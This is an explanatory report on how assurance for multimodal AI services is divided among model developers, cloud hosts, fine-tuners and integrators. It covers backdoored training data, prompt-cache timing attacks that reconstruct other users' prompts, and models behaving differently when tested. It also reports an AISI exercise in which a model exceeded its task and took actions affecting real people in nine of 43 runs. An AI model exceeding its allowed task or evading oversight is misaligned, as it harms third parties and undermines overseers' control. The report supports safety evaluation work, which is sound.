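# Multimodal generative AI services: how assurance responsibility is divided among model developers, hosts, fine-tuners and integrators

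## The parts of a multimodal generative AI service and the firms that run them

A multimodal generative AI service takes in and produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images, audio and video. Several firms are usually involved in providing it. A model developer trains the base model and releases it, either through an interface or as weights (the trained parameters) that others can download. A host runs the model on its computers and answers requests to it. A fine-tuner changes the model's behaviour by training it further on new data. An integrator builds an application around the model by adding instructions, data, tools and an interface. A deploying organisation offers the finished application to its staff or customers. One firm may have several of these roles.

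Assurance means evidence-backed grounds for trusting that a stated safety or security claim is true. For a multimodal generative AI service, several firms usually hold the evidence, and each knows its own part best.

In an invented example, an insurer offers its customers a claims assistant that a software firm built. A developer trained the vision and speech model that the assistant uses, a specialist in vehicle damage fine-tuned it, and a cloud company hosts it. After a collision, a customer sends the assistant a photograph of the car's front wheel and a voice message asking whether it is safe to drive home. The assistant answers in speech and returns a generated image of the car with the damaged parts coloured in.

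### The path of one request

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, divides a hosted model service into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly and output. The customer's message enters at context assembly, which the software firm runs. The firm's application combines the photo and the recording with a system prompt (standing instructions, such as never to promise a payment), the customer's policy from the insurer's database, and anything it has stored from earlier conversations. It sends all of this as one request.

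The request then reaches the interface, a gateway at the cloud company. The gateway checks the caller's credentials, enforces usage limits and content rules, and counts tokens, the small units of content by which hosts bill. The request then goes to the inference runtime, which runs the trained model. The runtime schedules the request, groups it with requests from other customers and processes them together on shared chips. The model it loads comes from the supply layer, where the developer trained it and the specialist fine-tuned it.

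A language model cannot process a photo or a recording directly. *vLLM-Omni* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for running multimodal models, says that encoders usually convert each input into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in a space that the language model shares. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, a language model named the Thinker produces the reply as text. A second language model, the Talker, produces codes for sound, and a vocoder turns those codes into a waveform. To generate an image, GLM-Image uses a language model with 9 billion parameters to produce tokens that represent the picture. A separate network with 7 billion parameters then renders the picture by diffusion, which means removing noise step by step from a random start.

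The claims assistant needs both routes, so "the model" in its contracts may well refer to six networks: two encoders, the Thinker, the Talker, the vocoder and the image generator. The Talker receives the Thinker's internal states as well as its text, so it does not simply read the written reply aloud, and testers who check only the text could miss a fault in what the customer hears. *M* (2026), which describes another serving system, also lists designs that divide the work differently: unified models that use one shared backbone to interpret and generate images, and models for robots that turn a camera image and an instruction into an action.

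The design an integrator chooses determines how much of this chain it can see. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for application builders, describes three designs. In the simplest, a single model interprets the audio, selects an action and responds in speech. In a chained pipeline, the application runs speech recognition, then a text model, then speech generation, and can store the transcript or apply policy checks between stages. The integrator can also replace each stage independently, so one conversation may involve three suppliers. In the third design, GPT-Live handles the spoken conversation while a separate backend does the reasoning, and the integrator may choose a backend from another provider.

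The answer returns through the gateway to the application, which shows or plays it and may act on it, such as by opening a claim. Guardrails, the filters that check inputs or outputs, can sit at several points on this path, and it can easily become unclear who owns them. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats a programmed guardrail as part of the model unless the model's creator obtained it from a separate entity. An insurer would need to know which case applies to work out who is responsible for a filter.

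Zhou and colleagues assign the model, the runtime and the gateway to a single "provider". In the claims assistant, three firms divide this work.

### Who runs the model

The firms that run the five layers can vary from one service to another. When an integrator uses a developer's own interface, the developer trains and runs the model and controls the gateway, while the integrator controls the instructions and data it sends. The integrator receives outputs but, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out, does not necessarily have insight into or oversight of the model's internal workings.

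When a developer's model is sold through another firm's cloud, the product's name is a poor guide to which firm runs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and processes the data. In the second offering, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles login, access rules and billing. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High (a US government security authorisation) or readiness for HIPAA (the US health-privacy law). An insurer that knew only that it was using "Claude on AWS" would not know which firm's evidence to ask for.

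Which firm runs a model offered through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, depends on the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, while Anthropic runs Claude. One engineer expected the Claude arrangement to upset some German businesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose, for some models, whether Anthropic's service runs on Azure's machines or Anthropic's own.

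These arrangements also change while the service keeps the same name. At launch, Anthropic said in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that it would process customers' data outside the AWS boundary. It now uses AWS infrastructure to run the models and store content, although it might still do so elsewhere for workspaces created before September 18, 2026. Anthropic also says that "subservices might change without notice". A customer's record of the arrangement at launch would now be out of date.

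An organisation can avoid using a host by running an open-weight model itself, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Software such as vLLM-Omni makes this practical for multimodal models by giving each stage its own engine and letting the operator set how much memory and how many chips each engine gets. The organisation then controls the runtime and the gateway, and has to secure both. In a related form, private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Zhou and colleagues call this common in finance, healthcare and government.

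Resellers and routing services add another firm between the customer and the model. OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one account, is one of the customers Anthropic quotes in its launch announcement. A firm that uses Claude this way depends on OpenRouter, on Anthropic as operator and on AWS for access. The reseller says which upstream model answers, but the customer cannot verify this without extra mechanisms.

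At the other extreme one firm does everything. OpenAI trains models, runs them and offers ChatGPT to the public.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | Who runs it | Who controls the gateway | Who assembles instructions and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | Developer | Developer | Developer | Integrator |
| Another firm's cloud, cloud company operating | Developer | Cloud company | Cloud company | Integrator |
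| Another firm's cloud, developer operating | Developer | Developer | Shared: the cloud company handles login and billing | Integrator |
| Self-hosted open weights | Developer, then anyone who fine-tunes | Integrator or deploying organisation | Integrator or deploying organisation | Integrator |
| Reseller | Upstream developer, on the reseller's word | Upstream host or the reseller | Reseller, in front of any upstream gateway | Integrator |
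| One firm | Same firm | Same firm | Same firm | Same firm |

Any of these rows can also involve a fine-tuner. Zhou and colleagues also describe decentralised services, in which different layers or pieces of a model run on different parties' machines.

### Terms for claims and evidence

Safety is about the harm that the service may do to people, including in ordinary use. The claims assistant is unsafe if it tells a customer that a car with a broken steering arm is fit to drive. Security is about protection against people who attack or misuse the service. For example, a stranger should not be able to obtain the customer's photo or policy.

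A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. One example is multi-factor login, which AWS's *Data protection* recommends for every account. The host supplies the mechanism, but the customer has to use it, so even a simple control can depend on two firms.

An attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether stated controls exist and work. An auditor might report that over six months the cloud company withdrew departing employees' access within a day, as its own rules require. A certification is a certification body's statement that a product, service or management system meets a standard, such as a certificate that the software firm's security management meets ISO/IEC 27001. Assurance is broader than either, and the insurer could gain some by running several hundred photographs of known damage through the assistant and keeping the results.

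### Harm, prevention and evidence in different hands

Suppose the assistant tells the customer the car is safe, and the wheel fails on the way home. The customer complains to the insurer, so the insurer hears of it first. The fault may lie in the specialist's training pictures, the developer's image encoder, the software firm's instructions or the way the cloud company runs the model, and only the firm responsible for that part can repair it. The record of what the model received and returned may be in the cloud company's logs. So one firm may see the harm, another may be able to prevent it, and a third may hold the evidence.

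In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same split as a problem of knowledge. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt a model work closer to where harm occurs and are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand the use best but may not know about weaknesses that a firm further up the supply chain has already found. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk stays hidden from the user: a supplier keeps it confidential, a supplier has not noticed it, or it arises only when several firms' technologies interact. The third is the hardest for assurance, since each firm could test its own part honestly and find nothing wrong.

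Fine-tuning widens the gap. A fine-tuner can work without knowing how the developer built the base model, and the developer need not know how or why anyone fine-tunes it (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026). One firm also cannot always fix a problem alone. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by BSR, a consultancy that advises large companies, gives the example of a chatbot that produces hate speech. Preventing this may take new safety filters in the application, further fine-tuning of the model and cleaner training data, each of which is a different firm's core business. BSR adds that the firms closest to the harm may lack the skills or money to act, and recommends a single point of contact to coordinate remedies and prevent "finger-pointing".

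Amazon Bedrock's staff copy each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so, according to AWS, developers cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the models' replies. Some developers nevertheless require human review of prompts and replies as a condition of access to their models. AWS's *Data retention* describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic requires review. Customers cannot use these models until they permit it. AWS then keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them.

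Azure's arrangement is nearly the reverse. When Claude runs on Azure's machines, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays in storage on Azure for Anthropic to review, and the scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers go to its own systems. Two insurers using the same developer's models could therefore need to ask different firms for records of the same kind of failure.

### A concentrated and entangled supply chain

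The firms in these chains often have other ties to one another. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the relationships reported in them, such as supply, investment and partnership. After filtering, their map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most connected. The top tenth of firms account for about 80% of ties between companies, and for about 85% where the ties concern models or computing hardware.

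Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures, the share held by the top tenth and the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality), support this from the end of 2023. The third, an estimate of how many equal-sized firms would give the same degree of concentration, has also grown, which on its own would suggest a more even spread.

The documents link Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months, with investment among the ties in every month. They link Anthropic and Google in 44 months, through a mixture of investment, supply and partnership. Some ties are circular. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A host may therefore be its supplier's investor, customer and competitor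 at the same time, and an insurer that buys from two firms to spread its risk may find that both depend on the same company.

The figures count publicly reported relationships, so they do not measure market share. Cen and colleagues think weighting firms by revenue would probably show more concentration. They began their searches from 36 large model providers and worked in English, which favours the best-known part of the chain. About four-fifths of the links are supported by only one document. The extraction seems sound. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. Private deals are missing, so a contract between a small fine-tuning specialist and an insurer's software firm would probably never appear on such a map, and the insurer would have to ask its suppliers to find that link.

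## What the model developer controls and can show

A model developer's decisions affect every service that uses its model. The developer selects the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, tests for dangerous abilities, secures the weights and decides when a new version replaces an old one. The software firm behind the claims assistant can write instructions and test the answers, but it cannot find out on its own whether the developer's training images included cars with broken steering arms.

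### Choices made before release

A developer can filter its training data to keep out material such as private recordings or instructions for making weapons. It can also search for examples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave on a particular cue. This hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, may be impossible to remove once a model has learned it, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025).

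Outsiders learn little about this stage. Stanford CRFM grades developers on openness, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company 0 for disclosure of how it acquired the data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, its users and its human trainers. An insurer could not tell from that list whether the training data included many images of damaged cars.

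The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. After this training, the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI produces these models by changing the later stages of training, and gives outside experts access to them. Biology specialists tested one on their own scenarios, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

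A model's capabilities and its refusals need separate tests. Outside organisations that checked OpenAI's models for cyber and biological risks tested them with and without safety measures. Results without the measures indicate what an attacker could obtain if every refusal failed, and the difference between the two sets indicates how much protection the measures add.

OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attack, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve with a downloaded copy. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and recorded which recommendations it had adopted. The assessors checked the reasoning and evidence but did not run the experiment themselves.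 Such a review is weaker than an independent test, but it may be the best available for work on this scale.

Protecting the weights matters because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's gateway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. When a cloud company runs the model, it also holds a copy, so the weights are no more secure than the host keeps them.

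The developer also controls model versions. Suppose the software firm tests the assistant on 500 photographs in March, and in June the developer points the same model name at a newer version. The March results are then for a model that the firm's customers no longer use. A dated version that stays fixed until an announced retirement gives the firm time to repeat the test before it switches.

### Protections inside and around the weights

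Some of a developer's protections are trained into the model's parameters and are copied with them. Others consist of separate software or work done by staff where the model runs.

| Protection | Where it sits | What happens when another firm runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Inside the weights | The effect remains, though later training can add what the developer left out |
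| Trained refusals | Inside the weights | They remain, though further training can weaken them |
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | Around the weights | They operate only if the developer supplies them and the host runs them, or the host builds its own |
| Monitoring of accounts for patterns of misuse | Around the weights | The host has to do it, or give the developer the records |
| Checks on who may have access | At the gateway | The host sets its own |

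A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives some idea of how a model can behave without the developer's safeguards. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models, and that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. As far as Anthropic's account shows, AISI did not run the same exercise with the safeguards on, so an integrator cannot work out from this figure how many of those actions the safeguards would have stopped.

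Software around a model can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in its classifiers went undetected for eleven months. Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. An integrator would have had little chance of spotting the gap, because a missing classifier makes no difference to ordinary requests.

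An integrator therefore needs to know which arrangement a developer tested. Test results from the developer's own interface reflect both the weights and the surrounding software. They may carry over to Claude on Azure's machines, where Anthropic's safety classifiers still operate. But an insurer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it without that software gets only the protections in the first two rows of the table.

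### Refusals in text, images and speech

A developer teaches a model to refuse largely by example, and it may have many written examples but far fewer pictures or recordings. The model learns to understand images through different training, which connects pictures with words across millions of ordinary cases. It can therefore become good at understanding a request in a picture before it has learned to refuse one. An encoder turns a photographed sentence into different embeddings from those of the same sentence typed, so training the model to refuse the typed version may have little effect on how it responds to the photographed one.

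Inputs that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, a user might share a photograph of a front wheel with a broken steering arm and ask aloud, "Can I drive home?" A model that learned caution from written descriptions of broken steering would have to recognise the fault in the picture and then connect it to the question.

Speech models have to handle accents, background noise and poor telephone lines, all of which change the sound that reaches the encoder. If one model handles audio from end to end, there may be no transcript for a text filter to check.

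A fair test of transfer would give the model the same requests as text, images and speech, and compare how often it refuses each. Testers would also have to check that the model understood the request in each form. If a model gives no harmful answer because it cannot read a blurred image, a careless scorer would mistake that for safety, and the failure would appear only when a later version of the model could read the image. Testers should include harmless requests too, because a model that refused every photograph of a damaged car would score well on safety but be useless to the insurer.

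Developers' published accounts of such testing can be hard for an integrator to apply. In 2024 OpenAI reported on tests of GPT-4o, an early model that could take in and produce speech. More than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, looked for failures from early March to late June. They used an internal tool in the first three phases of testing and the full iPhone app in the fourth and last.

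The testing was broad, which is important for a spoken product because language and accent matter. But the app was OpenAI's own, with OpenAI's instructions and interface, while the software firm would have built on the programming interface (API), which OpenAI was still testing when it published the account. Testers also worked on several snapshots of the model at different stages of safety training, so a weakness found in April might have gone by June, and a new one might have appeared. The counts of testers and languages show how much effort went into testing, but an integrator would still need failure rates for each kind of input in the version it uses.

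### Evidence a developer can pass on

Developers usually document a model in a system card, a public account of its abilities, tests and known risks. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to use these cards to report risk factors to downstream developers, regulators and users. They also recommend recording which safety measures the developer considered and why it chose the ones it did. An integrator can use that record to see what the developer decided to leave to others.

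Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may leave details of security weaknesses out of public documents if they could help attackers, especially if the developer shares them with auditors or with organisations that exchange threat information. This is sensible, but a small software firm may not belong to any such organisation. It would then have to ask the developer for the details under a confidentiality agreement, or build on the model without knowing about weaknesses the developer had already found.

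Test reports from outsiders also come with conditions. In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes results from any model version that OpenAI has not released publicly, so an assessor who finds a fault in a pre-release version needs OpenAI's permission to warn the firms that will build on the finished model. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. It includes summaries of many assessments in its system cards.

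Even with a candid model card, the insurer would still need to run its own tests. A developer can report how often its model misreads images in general, but it has probably never tested whether the model can tell a scratched wheel from a bent one in a photograph that a shaken driver took in the rain. The developer can disclose which kinds of image it has and hasn't tested, so that the software firm and the insurer know where to begin their own tests.

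### Outside scrutiny of developers

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that serious harm can begin while the developer is using a model internally, long before release, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo, a company that studies deception by AI models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

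METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has done much of the published work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. That spring, METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

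In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's treatment of the risk of catastrophe from models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A finding based on limited abilities may not hold for the next model, so an integrator should not assume that it does.

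The review was lightweight and drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). The team's six members work with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

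The first results show that redaction can remove much of the evidence behind a published conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review drew on a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from that study, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

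Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Their work differs considerably:

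- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

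In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both assessors can tell readers how such limits affected their conclusions.

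Both developers have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. None of the four agreements covers a separate host or an application that another firm has built, so a developer may be able to keep the pledge without anyone examining either.

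The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on catastrophic risk, training and the developers' own use of their models. Anthropic's risk report also considers use by customers, but treats catastrophic harm from it as less likely than harm from internal use. An insurer could learn something from these assessments about how seriously its supplier takes safety, but almost nothing about how the cloud company runs the model or whether the claims assistant gives sound advice about a wheel.

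### Safety as a property of the model or of the service

Many people who work on these assessments doubt that anyone can call a model safe without considering its surroundings. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. If the claims assistant wrongly reports that "the wheel looks undamaged", the mistake is tolerable when the reader is a claims handler who will send an engineer, but could be fatal when the reader is about to join a motorway. No test of the model alone could separate these cases, because the model and its output are the same in both.

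Only the model developer can reduce some risks. If an image encoder discards the fine detail that reveals a crack, no instruction from the integrator can restore it. An integrator also cannot remove a backdoor that it does not know about. Once a developer has released weights with a dangerous ability, people who want to misuse it will run the model without filters. Developers would have little reason to fix these problems if they could answer every complaint by blaming the application.

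Both arguments are right, but about different risks, so it helps to ask which firm could reduce each one. The software firm could stop the assistant from giving any advice about driving and have it offer a tow truck instead. That would remove most of the danger from a misread wheel without changing the model, but the firm could do nothing comparable about poisoned training data.

Barrett and colleagues turn this into a general principle that an organisation should take responsibility for a risk task if it has enough information or capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. They include capability that the organisation has the opportunity to develop, so a firm cannot escape a duty merely by choosing not to develop it. The principle is a good guide to who should act, but it can assign the same task to two firms. The developer and the specialist in vehicle damage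 could both test the model on photographs of wheels, and each might reasonably expect the other to do it.

Responsibility can also get lost within a developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to assign four internal responsibilities. Risk oversight means supervising how the company handles serious risks. Risk ownership means managing those risks day to day, and risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work. Risk assurance means giving the company's leadership independent grounds to believe the arrangements are adequate. The developer must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. A software firm with a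 question about a weakness in the image encoder could use that description to find out who at the developer should be able to answer it.

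## What the host can change, and how customers can check it

A developer's model can behave differently when a host runs it, because the host chooses the serving software, numerical precision, settings and often the filters. None of these choices changes the model's name. In the claims assistant, the cloud company makes these choices, and the software firm sees only the answers, response times and a token count.

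### What happens to a request at the host

The host also uses the gateway's credential check to identify which requests belong to the same customer. If the software firm used one key for five insurers, the cloud company would treat all five as one customer, and the software firm would have to keep the insurers' requests separate.

The runtime batches requests from several customers because a chip can process many together in little more time than it takes to process one. The order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on the batch, and each order gives slightly different rounding errors. The same photograph may therefore get a slightly different answer at a busy time, so customers can't detect tampering just by sending a request twice and looking for a changed word.

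A language model computes intermediate results, called key-value states, for every token it reads. If two requests begin with the same text, such as the assistant's standing instructions, the host can cache the states from the first request and reuse them for the second. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites tests in which this made graphics chips 1.5 to 10 times faster, and notes that OpenAI gives a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models. Reusing the states for an identical opening makes the answer arrive sooner without changing it.

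Many hosts also quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four bits, so quantisation lets the host use fewer chips. A quantised model may still write fluent English while making more mistakes on hard questions, so a quick trial might not reveal the difference.

The host's software also puts each request into the format that the model learned in training, and applies settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It may have to resize a photograph before passing it to the encoder. A mistake in any of these steps can make a good model give poor answers.

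The host may also run filters. It can make them stricter, which may block harmless questions, or remove them to save money. Zhou and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trained using a written set of rules. An improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests, so a host that left it out could cut its computing by about a fifth.

Services often send an answer in pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which researchers watched the encrypted traffic from commercial assistants, reconstructed 29% of the responses and identified the topic of 55%.

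The host also keeps logs, which may contain the customer's photograph and voice. It counts the tokens for the bill, and usually nobody else can check that count.

### Caches shared between customers

A cache can reveal one customer's request to another. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text to the same host and measure how long the first token of the reply takes to arrive. An unusually fast reply suggests that somebody sent the same text recently.

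Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers timed 250 responses to these partly matching prompts and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if the probability of the difference arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

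Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, that model was an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within each customer organisation. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

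The audit showed that accounts shared a cache, but the researchers did not use the cache to steal anyone's prompt. An attacker would still have to guess the text, but can make this easier by guessing one token at a time and keeping each guess that produces a fast reply. Zhou and colleagues report that an attack called PromptPeek reconstructed other users' prompts this way on common open-source serving software.

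Fahey ran a follow-up on OpenAI and two other hosts, Groq and Fireworks, between November 12 and December 8, 2025. Two accounts did not share a cache when they contacted any of these hosts directly, but they did when they went through OpenRouter, the routing service. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported a cache hit every time one account sent text that the other had just used, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of cases. Fireworks' response times also gave strong evidence of sharing.

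OpenRouter had been sending its users' requests under its own credentials. Each host separated its own customers correctly but treated all those users as one customer. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own keys for the host. Fahey tested only one model at each host, with random text, and the results apply to late 2025. Any reseller that pools its customers under one account could create the same problem, and neither the reseller nor the host would necessarily notice.

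Some caches for image generation store partly finished images and reuse them when a later prompt is only similar. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks on a replica of NIRVANA, a cache designed at Adobe. An attacker could use response times and similarities between the returned pictures to work out which of their own prompts matched the same cached prompt, a step towards learning someone else's prompt. With a cache like this, the result also depends on what other customers have requested. If the claims assistant used one, its picture of a damaged car could take its composition from another customer's picture.

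### A definition of service integrity

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two conditions. For every request *x* in a workload *X*:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *M\** is the model the customer contracted for, and *S* is whatever the host actually runs.
- *M\*(x)* and *S(x)* are the probability distributions of their complete outputs for request *x*, at the published settings. These outputs include any hidden reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees.
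- *D* is a measure of the distance between the two distributions, which the customer and host agree in their contract.
- *ε* is the largest distance they will accept, to allow for harmless differences such as those from batching.
- *τ_S(x)* is the number of tokens the service really used, *π* is the published price formula, and *c(S, x)* is the amount billed.

The definition compares distributions because a model can properly give several answers to the same question. A customer who sees only one answer cannot tell whether either condition holds. If *ε* is too small, ordinary rounding differences will count as violations, but if it is too large, the host can compress the model heavily and still comply.

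Suppose the host charges $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One request to the claims assistant uses 3,000 input tokens, 2,000 of them cached, and 400 output tokens. The correct price is:

(1,000 × $2 + 2,000 × $0.20 + 400 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0064

A million such requests should cost $6,400. If the host reports 600 output tokens for each request instead of 400, the bill becomes $8,400. The software firm can multiply the reported tokens by the published prices and get $8,400, so the invoice looks correct. If the host reports the tokens honestly but does not apply the cache discount, the bill is $10,000, and the firm can find the error with the same calculation.

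The host could also make the model produce 200 unnecessary tokens of hidden reasoning and charge for them. The bill would again be $8,400, and the token count would be accurate. But the service would break the distance condition, because its complete output would no longer match the contracted model's. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that hidden reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the visible answer, so a host could add many unnecessary tokens this way.

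Service integrity also requires that model files run only the declared computation. Researchers who scanned Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

### What tests of hosts have found

In summer 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether nine hosts were serving Meta's open-weight Llama models faithfully. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts repeatedly to each host and to a trusted copy of the weights, collecting an average of ten answers per prompt. To compare two answers, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated:

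average match between two trusted answers + average match between two host answers − 2 × average match between a trusted answer and a host answer

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To learn how large the result can be by chance, a tester can draw both sets from the trusted copy many times. In simulations with known changes, such as compression and watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%.

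The hosts offered four Llama models at 31 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model), and 11 of these differed from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each of Fireworks' and Replicate's. Every endpoint from Azure, Anyscale, DeepInfra and Together passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together and say that no host saw the results before publication. They allowed hosts to use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so ordinary 16-bit serving did not count as a failure.

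Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the test could not show what a host had changed, and different answers are not always worse. On coding tasks, a version's distance from the original was only moderately related to its accuracy. At the time, only two of the nine hosts disclosed techniques that could change a model's answers.

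Developers have since begun testing hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, received complaints about tool calls, which are model outputs that instruct the application to take an action, such as opening a claim. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service. It checks whether the model calls tools at the right time and in the required format.

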